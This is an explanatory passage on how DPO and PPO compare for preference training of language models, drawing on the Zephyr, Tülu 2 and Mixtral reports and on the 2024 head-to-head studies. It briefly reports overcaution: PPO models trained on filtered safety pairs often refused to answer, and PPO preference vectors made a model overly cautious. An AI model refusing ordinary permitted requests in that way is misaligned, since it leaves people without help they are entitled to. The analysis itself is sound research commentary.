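For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT model. The labelled summaries came from a different SFT model with similar training, so the data were offline but probably close to what the policy would generate.

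GPT-4 judged the results against human-written summaries of the same posts. The researchers sampled from each policy at several temperatures, which control randomness. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it samples from its own probabilities. At temperature 0, DPO had a win rate of about 61% and PPO had its best result, 57%. At high temperatures PPO could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's win rate fell much less. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen summaries brought no significant gain.

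The researchers then tested both policies on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, although neither had trained on news. Against the human-written summaries, DPO won 36% of comparisons at temperature 0 and PPO won 26%. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO's lead over PPO was larger than on Reddit posts. PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts, which evidently didn't help it much on news. Rafailov and colleagues call this initial evidence, which seems right because they tested only one policy of each kind on one new dataset.

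All these figures depend on GPT-4's judgement, so the researchers checked it against 25 volunteers from Stanford, mostly in computer science. The volunteers compared summaries from three sources with those of PPO at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged the same match-ups with two prompts. The simple prompt's criterion was how well a summary covered the important points, and the concise prompt added brevity.

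| Opponent of PPO at temperature 0 | DPO, temperature 0.25 | SFT, temperature 0.25 | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Opponent's win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Opponent's win rate, human judges | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Agreement between two human judges | 65% | Not measured | 87% |
| Number of human judgements | 272 | 122 | 199 |

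GPT-4 rated PPO above DPO with the simple prompt, but below it with the concise prompt. The researchers had noticed that GPT-4 tended to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and they used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones. But on individual pairs of DPO and PPO summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly less often with the concise prompt than with the simple one (67% against 70%). A four-point lead in GPT-4's ratings is therefore hard to trust without the human figures.

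Human judges favoured DPO by a modest margin. Treating the 272 judgements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 64% for DPO's win rate, but the correct interval is wider because two people judged each pair of summaries. They agreed only 65% of the time, compared with about 51% for random choices with the same overall win rate, so most of the summaries must have been close in quality.

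The SFT column raises some doubt about the PPO model. People preferred PPO to plain supervised fine-tuning in only 57% of 122 judgements, a split that could easily arise by chance if they had no preference. GPT-4 preferred PPO in 68% or 73% of cases, depending on the prompt. Because GPT-4 favoured PPO more than people did, these results suggest that the 61% and 57% in the main test don't exaggerate DPO's lead. But that lead is over a PPO model that people could barely distinguish from its starting point.

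### Dialogue without a working PPO model

The third test used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 dialogues between people and an assistant. Each dialogue ends with two responses from a large language model and a label showing which one a person preferred. No SFT model was available for this task, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses and used the result as the reference model. GPT-4 then compared each method's output with the preferred responses in the test data.

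For PPO, the researchers tried a publicly available model that other developers had trained on the same dataset. They found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the base Pythia-2.8B model. The PPO model was apparently larger, since its download name gives its size as 6B.

They therefore used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute. In this method, the model fine-tuned on the chosen responses writes 128 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Generating more than 128 answers brought no further improvement, but even 128 per prompt takes far too much computation for ordinary use. DPO matched or exceeded this baseline when each method used its best temperature. Among the computationally practical methods, only DPO produced answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen responses.

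Best-of-128 uses the same kind of reward model as PPO but no reinforcement learning. It therefore avoids PPO's instability, but it can only select responses that the fine-tuned model would already write occasionally. A well-trained PPO policy could do better or worse than best-of-128, so the dialogue result is useful evidence that DPO works on real conversations but almost no evidence of how it compares with PPO.

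The chosen responses were also a weak baseline, and GPT-4, the judge, made mistakes. In one example from the paper, the question is "what is 7 plus 2" and the dataset's preferred answer is 11. The DPO model answered nine, then added a long passage about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 picked 11 as the correct answer. In another example, the DPO model attributed the American entry into the Second World War to two alliances that never existed, and GPT-4 rightly rejected its answer.

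The three tests are good evidence that DPO can learn from preference pairs, with little tuning, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. The evidence that it equals or beats PPO is strong only for short film reviews. For summaries, the claim depends on a comparison with one PPO model whose strength is doubtful. Rafailov and colleagues listed larger models, behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and over-optimisation as open questions. In the dialogue test, DPO's win rate fell slightly late in training, and they wondered whether this was an early sign of over-optimisation.

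### A recipe that carried over to larger models

Developers who wanted better chat models answered the first question, which was about model size. In October 2023, a team at Hugging Face released Zephyr-7B, described in *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023). They started from Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used no human labels. For supervised fine-tuning, they filtered UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo, down to about 200,000.

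The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with 64,000 prompts. Each prompt has four responses from different language models, with scores from GPT-4. Tunstall and colleagues used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Always rejecting the worst response would have made the pairs easier to tell apart and less varied. The policy generated none of these responses, so training was entirely offline.

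Beta was 0.1, as in the original paper, and the batch size was 32. The peak learning rate was 0.0000005, half of the original value. The final model went through the SFT data once and the preference pairs three times. A typical run took two to four hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, or at most 64 GPU-hours. Stiennon and colleagues had used about 320 GPU-days for reinforcement learning on a policy of similar size. The hardware and the amount of data differed, so the ratio overstates how much DPO itself reduces compute, but it roughly indicates how much less compute the experiment now required.

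A month later, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Tülu 2, a family of models based on Meta's Llama 2. As Ivison, Wang and colleagues explain in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), they fine-tuned models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 326,154 examples. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with Zephyr's settings, unchanged at every size. To their surprise, training was stable throughout. The largest run took about a week on 512 of Google's TPU v3 chips, and they describe it as the first stable use of DPO at 70 billion parameters. (Nathan Lambert, whose book on RLHF came up earlier, is an author of both the Zephyr and the Tülu 2 reports, which may help to explain how quickly the recipe travelled.)

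In December the French company Mistral AI used DPO in a commercial product, the chat model Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) announced the model, which the company had trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The model has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token. The company published neither the preference data nor the training settings. The later technical report, *Mixtral of Experts* by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), adds only that DPO used "a paired feedback dataset".

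### How much DPO added to supervised fine-tuning

Most of the published gains are on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and its score is the win rate against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Model | MT-Bench after SFT | MT-Bench after DPO | AlpacaEval after SFT | AlpacaEval after DPO |
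|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, one pass of DPO | 6.64 | 7.00 | 85.7% | 86.1% |
| Zephyr-7B, final model | 6.64 | 7.34 | 85.7% | 90.6% |
| Tülu 2, 7B | 6.30 | 6.27 | 73.9% | 85.1% |
| Tülu 2, 13B | 6.70 | 7.00 | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| Tülu 2, 70B | 7.49 | 7.89 | 86.6% | 95.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Not published | 8.30 | Not published | Not published |

Tunstall and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave the same SFT model one pass of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.64 to 6.19, whereas one pass of DPO on the same dataset raised it to 7.00. The gain seems to have come from the contrast between good and worse responses, since training on the good ones alone did not help. On AlpacaEval, one pass of DPO added 0.4 percentage points, well within the standard error of 1.2 points, although they describe a large increase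 on both benchmarks.

Two other experiments tested how much DPO depends on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Without SFT, the DPO model scored only 4.76 on MT-Bench. It never properly learned the chat format, and after its answer it kept printing the markers that separate speakers' turns. When the SFT model had gone through its data more than once, longer DPO training made the result worse.

Zephyr's training curves showed strong overfitting. After one pass through the data, the model ranked every training pair correctly, but two more passes improved its chat scores, so perfect accuracy on the training pairs was a poor signal for when to stop.

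The Tülu 2 results come from a wider set of tests and are more mixed. DPO raised AlpacaEval scores by 8 to 11 points at every size, but MT-Bench did not improve for the 7B model. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by half a point or less. On TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, the 13B model lost 13.5 points and the 70B model lost 17.8. Ivison and colleagues attribute these losses to the training data, which was mostly English. The TydiQA loss lowered the 70B model's average over seven benchmarks from 73.8 to 72.1. That model's answers on AlpacaEval also became about 40% longer.

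GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, which was used to train Zephyr and Tülu 2, and then judged the finished models. Tunstall and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since GPT-4 tends to favour wordy answers and models trained on its own output. Scores also depended on which version of GPT-4 was the judge. Ivison and colleagues used one fixed version and list Zephyr at 86.3% on AlpacaEval, four points below the figure in Zephyr's own report. They also found that UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, so they left that test out of their comparisons. This overlap makes the TruthfulQA score in the Zephyr report unreliable.

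Human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models, gave some independent support. On 22 December 2023, Mixtral Instruct had a rating of 1121, Tülu 2 70B had 1110, and Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, had 1077. On the standard Elo scale, Mixtral's 44-point lead over Llama 2 Chat means winning about 56% of the time, a modest advantage. Its 11-point lead over Tülu 2 corresponds to about 52%, which does not fit well with the description "best open-weights model by a large margin" in the report by Jiang and colleagues. The votes show that people liked these models, but not how much DPO contributed to Mixtral, because Mistral AI released no score for the model before DPO.

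### Why nobody waited for a PPO comparison

None of these reports compares DPO with PPO on the same base model and data. The closest comparison was with Xwin-LM, a family of open models that other developers had trained with PPO on AI feedback. The 7B version scored 6.19 on MT-Bench, far below Zephyr's 7.34. But Zephyr started from Mistral 7B, a stronger base model than the Llama 2 model behind Xwin-LM. Mistral AI's instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B scored 6.84 without DPO, so the base model could account for much of the gap.

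At 70 billion parameters, Xwin-LM and Tülu 2 both started from Llama 2, and neither was clearly ahead. Xwin-LM scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval (95.8% against 95.1%) with longer answers, and Tülu 2 scored higher on MT-Bench (7.89 against 7.53). Llama 2 70B Chat, trained from the same base with RLHF, scored only 6.86 on MT-Bench. Most of Tülu 2's lead over it came from supervised fine-tuning, since Tülu 2 scored 7.49 before DPO, so the gap is not a clear win for DPO over RLHF.

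In practice, a small team chose between adding DPO to an SFT model and leaving the model as it was. DPO needed only a file of preference pairs and one more short training run. Human comparisons had been the expensive part of projects such as Llama 2 Chat, and UltraFeedback removed that cost because anyone could download its GPT-4 ratings. The code and settings were also public, and Tülu 2 had shown that they worked unchanged on a model ten times the size of Zephyr.

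Ivison and colleagues chose DPO because it was simple to implement, and they left a comparison with PPO at scale to future work. That comparison would have taken much more effort and might have been inconclusive. They could have trained a reward model on the same public pairs, but they would then have had to tune the reinforcement learning, and a poor result could have come from either the method or the settings. Rafailov and colleagues had already run into this problem with the dialogue model they downloaded. Researchers made the comparison in 2024, with far more carefully tuned PPO.

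## Comparisons with PPO on the same tasks, 2024

Two research groups compared DPO with PPO in 2024, and both found that PPO performed better. In April, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported that PPO beat DPO on dialogue, safety and competitive programming, with a very large gap on the hardest programming problems. In June, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that PPO led by an average of only 0.7 points across eleven benchmarks when both methods used the same preference pairs. Much of the difference between these results comes from PPO's reward, which was based on running each generated program against test cases in the programming tasks, but came only from a reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO in the June experiments.

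### Dialogue

ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO-style RLHF, yet many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO. This discrepancy led Xu and colleagues to ask whether DPO was the better method or whether academic PPO runs had poor settings.

Their dialogue test used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, for which Rafailov and colleagues had lacked a working PPO model. The researchers trained policies with DPO, PPO and iterative DPO, all starting from Llama 2 7B. In each round of iterative DPO, the latest policy generated new responses, a learned reward model labelled them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs with the latest policy as the new reference model. A separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project, not used in training, scored the finished policies. GPT-4 also compared their answers with those of the SFT model and with the dataset's chosen responses.

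| | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reward | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Wins, ties, losses against SFT | – | 53, 31, 16 | 54, 33, 13 | 58, 29, 13 |
| Wins, ties, losses against chosen responses | – | 55, 21, 24 | 55, 18, 27 | 57, 21, 22 |

Iterative DPO closed a little over 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO, as measured by the evaluation reward. The three methods performed almost equally when GPT-4 judged them against the same opponents.

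In direct comparisons on 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated PPO's response better on 42 and DPO's better on 30, with 28 ties. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. If GPT-4 were equally likely to pick either method, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 would occur about one time in five. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, with 36 wins, 28 losses and 36 ties.

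Human judges gave similar results. PPO had 45 wins, 26 ties and 29 losses against DPO, and 38 wins, 29 ties and 33 losses against iterative DPO. Four people judged each pair, and GPT-4 agreed with them about 60% of the time. PPO did better than DPO with human judges, GPT-4 and the evaluation reward, so its lead is probably real, but it is modest. The reward scores may exaggerate the lead, because PPO and iterative DPO were both trained against a reward model, and two reward models can share a weakness, such as scoring long answers too highly.

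Both methods also needed broad data. When Xu and colleagues trained on only one subset of the helpfulness comparisons, PPO's evaluation reward fell from 0.718 to 0.602. DPO's fell from about 0.61 to 0.544, hardly better than the SFT model's.

### Safety and the starting model

The next dataset, SafeRLHF, has more than 30,000 expert comparisons. Its labels record which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. Xu and colleagues combined these labels into a single preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. The dataset's evaluation models then scored each policy's safety and its helpfulness relative to Beaver, the model the dataset's creators had released.

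| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safety rate | Helpfulness relative to Beaver |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
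| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after further SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

DPO reached a safety rate of only 55.4% on SafeRLHF when it started from a model trained on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers largely unrelated to SafeRLHF. Fine-tuning that model on safe responses from SafeRLHF before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. This supports the advice of Rafailov and colleagues to fine-tune on the chosen responses first when the preference pairs come from another source. PPO reached 99.5% without the extra fine-tuning, though the fine-tuning made it more helpful.

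Filtering the preference pairs raised DPO's safety rate further. Removing pairs of two unsafe responses helped, which is unsurprising because DPO would otherwise train the model to favour one of them. Removing pairs of two safe responses brought the rate to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful, because only those pairs had labels that rewarded helpfulness.

In their main results, Xu and colleagues compare this twice-filtered DPO model with PPO trained on unfiltered data. In an appendix, they apply the same filters to PPO. After both filters, PPO did worse than DPO on both measures, with a safety rate of 94.9% and a helpfulness score of −8.04, and it often refused to answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned only about safety from the remaining pairs, and a refusal is always safe. The comparison isn't exact, because the PPO and DPO runs apparently started from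 different SFT models, but it contradicts the paper's claim that PPO surpasses the other methods "in all cases".

Overall, PPO did better when each method had the data that suited it. No DPO run combined a safety rate above 90% with positive helpfulness, whereas PPO did so from either starting model. Iterative DPO reached a safety rate of 99.7% by its second round, matching PPO, but two more rounds hardly changed its helpfulness.

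### Programming problems with tests

APPS and CodeContests are collections of competitive programming problems with test cases. They contain no human preferences, so Xu and colleagues had to turn test results into training data. For PPO, they gave a program a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

The researchers built DPO's preference pairs for APPS by sampling five programs per problem from the base model and using the tests to sort them into correct and incorrect ones. For many problems all five failed, so they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. On CodeContests, they trained ordinary DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs, and they also ran iterative DPO. All the policies were versions of Code Llama, a family of models for programming.

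| Task and model size | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS introductory, 7B | 30.0% | – | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS introductory, 13B | 33.7% | – | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS introductory, 34B | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS interview level, 34B | 10.1% | – | 9.3% | 18.0% |
| APPS competition level, 34B | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

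The APPS figures are the share of problems solved within five attempts. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem. Most were discarded because they failed the examples in the problem statement, and ten were run on hidden tests. PPO's 22.4% was also higher than the 16.4% scored by AlphaCode, a specialised system with 41 billion parameters.

Iterative DPO never improved on supervised fine-tuning. PPO's advantage grew with model size, but at 7 billion parameters PPO didn't improve on supervised fine-tuning either.

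The model solved 15% of the problems before training with ordinary DPO. After one pass through the pairs, it scored zero and wrote mostly meaningless fragments of code. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, but Xu and colleagues don't report log-probabilities for the run. They also used a single learning rate for DPO, and a lower one might have avoided the collapse.

Another experiment on APPS varied the reference model, which was also the model training started from. Starting from the fine-tuned 13B model, DPO solved 12.8% of problems on average and PPO solved 15.1%. Starting from the pretrained model, which had not been fine-tuned on programming solutions, PPO still solved 13.8%, but DPO solved 0.24%. PPO could learn from the programs the pretrained model wrote, but DPO's pairs may have contained programs that this model would never have produced.

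The methods received unequal feedback on these tasks. PPO training used a test result for every program the model generated, over as many as 16 passes through the problems. Ordinary DPO used no test results for the model's own programs. Iterative DPO used them for only a few programs per problem, and on hard problems the chosen program was one the model had not written.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that PPO used the true reward and say that this doesn't affect their conclusions. The results still support choosing PPO over DPO when a program can check the answer. But training on a reward supplied by a program is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which avoids the main weakness of PPO-style RLHF, an inaccurate reward model. The programming results therefore can't show how PPO and DPO compare when all the feedback comes from human preferences.

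### The settings that made PPO strong

Xu and colleagues also measured the effect of their three improvements to PPO by adding them one after another to a plain version that used batches of 64 responses.

| Configuration | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory, 34B | APPS competition level, 34B | CodeContests, any of 1,000 programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
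| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| With large batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Without it, the size of an update depends heavily on how many programs in the batch passed. Adding it alone raised the introductory APPS score from 18.0% back to roughly the level of the SFT model.

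Large batches, 512 responses by default, make each update less noisy. If 2% of the programs for a set of hard problems pass their tests, a batch of 64 has one or two successes to learn from on average, and sometimes none, while a batch of 512 has about ten.

The moving reference model is an exponential moving average of the policy's parameters, so it follows the policy slowly. A fixed reference model may be too restrictive when the policy has much to learn. With a moving one, the KL penalty mainly limits how fast the policy changes. PPO then optimises a slightly different objective from DPO, whose derivation assumes a fixed reference model.

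The choice of settings was enough to reverse the result on APPS. Plain PPO scored 18.0%, below iterative DPO's 34.2%, and a researcher who tested only plain PPO could have concluded that PPO was unsuitable for the task. This makes weak PPO baselines in other papers hard to interpret. On dialogue, however, plain PPO already scored 0.706, above iterative DPO's 0.678, so the absence of the three changes doesn't explain why the PPO dialogue model that Rafailov and colleagues downloaded in 2023 performed so badly.

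Xu and colleagues gave DPO less attention than PPO. They tried several batch sizes and three values of beta but kept the learning rate at 0.000001. Beta hardly mattered on dialogue, where rewards were 0.609, 0.611 and 0.597 for values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. DPO went through the dialogue data twice and the programming data once, while PPO went through them five and 16 times. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. They stopped DPO after one pass on code because training had made the model worse. More training at the same settings therefore wouldn't have helped, but they left out the obvious test of searching over learning rates.

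### The same preference pairs for both methods

Ivison and colleagues, including much of the team that made Tülu 2, ran the second comparison. They started every run from the supervised fine-tuned version of the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model. For each of five datasets, they trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO. For PPO, they trained a reward model of the same size on the same pairs and used prompts from the same dataset. PPO generated extra responses during training, but both methods used the same preference labels.

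The researchers reduced the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, so four datasets had that many each and Chatbot Arena had 20,465. The eleven benchmarks covered factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The SFT model's average score was 56.8.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes on web answers | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
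| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Visitors to the website | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Helpful and Harmless | Hired annotators | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | A language model | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points, and Ivison and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. The individual leads are less certain. Their appendix lists another PPO run on UltraFeedback with the same setup that averaged 61.7 instead of 62.2. If nothing else changed, two runs of the same method can differ by half a point, which is most of the average lead. PPO's lead on all five datasets is therefore better evidence than any one of these figures.

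The averages by skill hide large differences between datasets:

| Skill | PPO's average lead | Smallest and largest lead across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 | −0.4 to 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 1.3 | −1.0 to 5.4 |
| Coding | 2.9 | 0.5 to 6.6 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | −8.0 to 2.2 |
| Safety | 2.3 | −0.7 to 12.1 |
| Instruction following | 0.1 | −1.1 to 1.6 |

PPO's lead in safety comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset. Volunteers on that site seem to prefer more toxic answers, and training on their votes reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. Without that dataset, PPO's average safety score is slightly below DPO's. PPO's smaller loss on Chatbot Arena therefore doesn't show that it makes models safer.

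Coding is the only skill in which PPO led on every dataset. Much of the gap arose because DPO lowered the coding score below the SFT model's 45.1 on three datasets, to 39.0 in the worst case, while PPO's scores stayed between 45.6 and 47.7. In reasoning, most of PPO's average lead comes from the Nectar dataset. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematical problems, even without examples of this in the prompt, and suggest that this may explain the gains.

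PPO scored lower than DPO on truthfulness for four of the five datasets, measured only by TruthfulQA, a benchmark that counts answers that are both truthful and informative. On Nectar, PPO scored 60.1 and DPO 68.1. UltraFeedback was the exception, with PPO at 71.5 and DPO at 69.3, so PPO does not inevitably do worse.

PPO led by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of the chat benchmark that corrects for length. GPT-4 again both labelled the UltraFeedback data and judged the outputs, so this result needs some caution. When Ivison and colleagues weakened PPO's KL penalty, its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising while its score on grade-school mathematics fell. With longer training, the policy similarly kept improving on AlpacaEval 2 over three passes, but it peaked after half a pass on a test of following precise instructions and after one pass on mathematics. A researcher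 could therefore get a different ranking by choosing another benchmark or stopping point.

The team repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B. The average score was 61.3 after supervised fine-tuning, 64.1 after DPO and 64.9 after PPO with a reward model of the same size. One sentence in the paper describes DPO as better than PPO in this experiment, but this is evidently a slip, since PPO's published score is higher.

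### Data, reward models and prompts

Before comparing DPO with PPO, Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. Average scores ranged from 51.5 with a 2024 set of Chatbot Arena votes to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. Without the two Chatbot Arena sets, whose low averages come largely from low safety scores, the range was still 56.2 to 61.0. The choice of dataset mattered several times as much as the choice between DPO and PPO.

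UltraFeedback includes an overall score for each response as well as separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Choosing the pairs by the overall score gave an average of 60.3, and choosing them by the mean of the separate scores gave 61.0, though the prompts and responses barely changed. This 0.7-point difference is as large as PPO's average lead over DPO.

The strength of the models that wrote the responses made little difference to the trained policies' average scores. Ivison and colleagues split the models behind UltraFeedback into strong, middle and weak groups and built 10,000 pairs from each group. Policies trained on these pairs averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. The researchers concluded that the labels matter more than the quality of the responses.

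*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes instead that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on that of the rejected ones. The results may conflict less than they appear to, because moving from weak to strong models improves the chosen and rejected responses together and can also narrow the difference between them. The UltraFeedback split therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the chosen response. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) again compares public datasets, holding the DPO procedure fixed. UltraMix, a small mixture selected by reward scores and quality, did better than larger individual datasets. These papers strengthen the case for putting effort into data, but neither tests whether PPO would benefit equally.

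PPO can also be improved by changing its reward model or its prompts. Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13B reward model with a 70B one, also trained on UltraFeedback. When they tested the reward models directly by using each to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, the larger one raised average performance by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8. After PPO training, the difference shrank to 0.6 points (62.8 against 62.2), most of it from grade-school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Training the small reward model on a larger mixture of datasets raised its score on a standard reward-model test from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse overall.

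Because PPO needs no labelled responses at this stage, it can also train on new prompts. Using prompts from the mathematics benchmark's training set and a 70B reward model, PPO reached 62% accuracy, compared with 46% for the SFT model. Such gains were narrow, and a mixture with more mathematics and coding prompts lowered the overall average from 62.8 to 62.4. With Llama 3, the same mixture lowered it from 65.8 to 58.9, mainly because reasoning scores collapsed.

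### Equal labels, unequal compute

Ivison and colleagues tuned DPO and PPO more evenly than Xu and colleagues did. They ran pilot experiments for both methods on the Helpful and Harmless data and UltraFeedback. For DPO, they tried beta values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, then settled on a beta of 0.01 and the learning rate from the Zephyr recipe. For PPO, they tried four strengths of the KL penalty, several batch configurations and up to three passes over the prompts.

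Their final PPO settings differ from those of Xu and colleagues. They normalised the advantages but used batches of 64, a fixed reference model and one pass over the prompts. Extra passes didn't help and sometimes made training collapse.

The disagreement about batches comes partly from different definitions. Xu and colleagues used more responses for each update. Ivison and colleagues mainly tested a change in which the policy generated 512 responses at once but was still updated on 64 at a time, so some responses came from a slightly outdated policy. Larger batches didn't change the reward on dialogue for Xu and colleagues either, and their gains came on programming problems, where successes were rare.

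On UltraFeedback, PPO took three days on 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips, after about ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. If all three jobs used the same number of chips, PPO used roughly nine times as much compute as DPO, including the reward model. Generating responses took up more than 95% of PPO's training time.

Generating 512 responses at once shortened a PPO run from 60 hours to 12, but its average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. DPO averaged 61.0 on the same data. The difference between the two PPO runs is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that PPO may need the slower setup to keep a clear lead over DPO.

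The high cost also shaped the comparison itself. Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs because of limited computing resources. In the earlier survey of datasets, DPO had trained on the larger versions:

| Dataset | Pairs in the larger version | DPO on the larger version | PPO on 60,908 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 158,530 | 58.1 | 57.9 |
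| Nectar | 180,099 | 59.2 | 58.7 |

DPO scored higher in all three cases. PPO might have gained from the extra pairs too, so this doesn't show that DPO is the better algorithm. But for a team that already has a large labelled dataset and little computing power, this comparison is more relevant than the one with equal data.

### New evidence and repetition since 2024

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) reports a narrower comparison. Its method records, as a vector, how training for or against a quality changes a model's weights, so that developers can later add or remove that change. The researchers produced these vectors for Llama 3.1 8B with both DPO and PPO. The PPO vectors balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the DPO vectors but made the model overly cautious.

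They also trained each version with three random seeds and measured how similar the resulting vectors were in direction, where 1 means identical. For the overall helpfulness vector, the average similarity was 0.999 with DPO and 0.257 with PPO. The researchers attribute PPO's variation to noise in the reward. DPO also trains on the same responses in every run, while PPO generates new ones each time, which could also contribute. Similar weights don't guarantee better answers, but the result fits PPO's reputation for being harder to reproduce. It also suggests that single PPO runs are less reliable, and most of the 2024 figures appear to depend on them.

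Many later statements about DPO and PPO contain no new measurements. For example, in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) reprint, with credit, Xu and colleagues' result of 42 wins, 28 ties and 30 losses, which comes from a single experiment on 100 prompts. They argue that reinforcement learning appears necessary to reach a model's full potential. They leave out the closer result against iterative DPO, although they recommend online DPO as a possible remedy.

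*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) still cites the original DPO paper for the claim that PPO performs worse than DPO, and the passage does not mention that both 2024 studies found the reverse.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) misreports a finding by Ivison and colleagues. The survey says they showed that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are of high quality. But PPO led by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, the best of their five datasets, which tied with Chatbot Arena for the largest lead in the study. The survey also lists benchmark scores for PPO and DPO on Llama 3 8B. The only sources cited beside them are the 2022 and 2023 papers that introduced InstructGPT and DPO, which can't be where the scores came from because they predate Llama 3.

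## Why the loss can fall while the model gets worse

The DPO model that lost all its ability to solve CodeContests problems had trained on accurately labeled programs, so bad labels can't explain the failure. Such failures are possible because a policy can lower the DPO loss by widening the margin between the preferred and rejected responses in every pair, even while the text it generates gets worse.

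### Responses outside the data

Xu and colleagues construct a very small example. Only three responses exist. The reference model gives the first two 50% each and the third nothing, and the data consist of a single pair in which the first response beats the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

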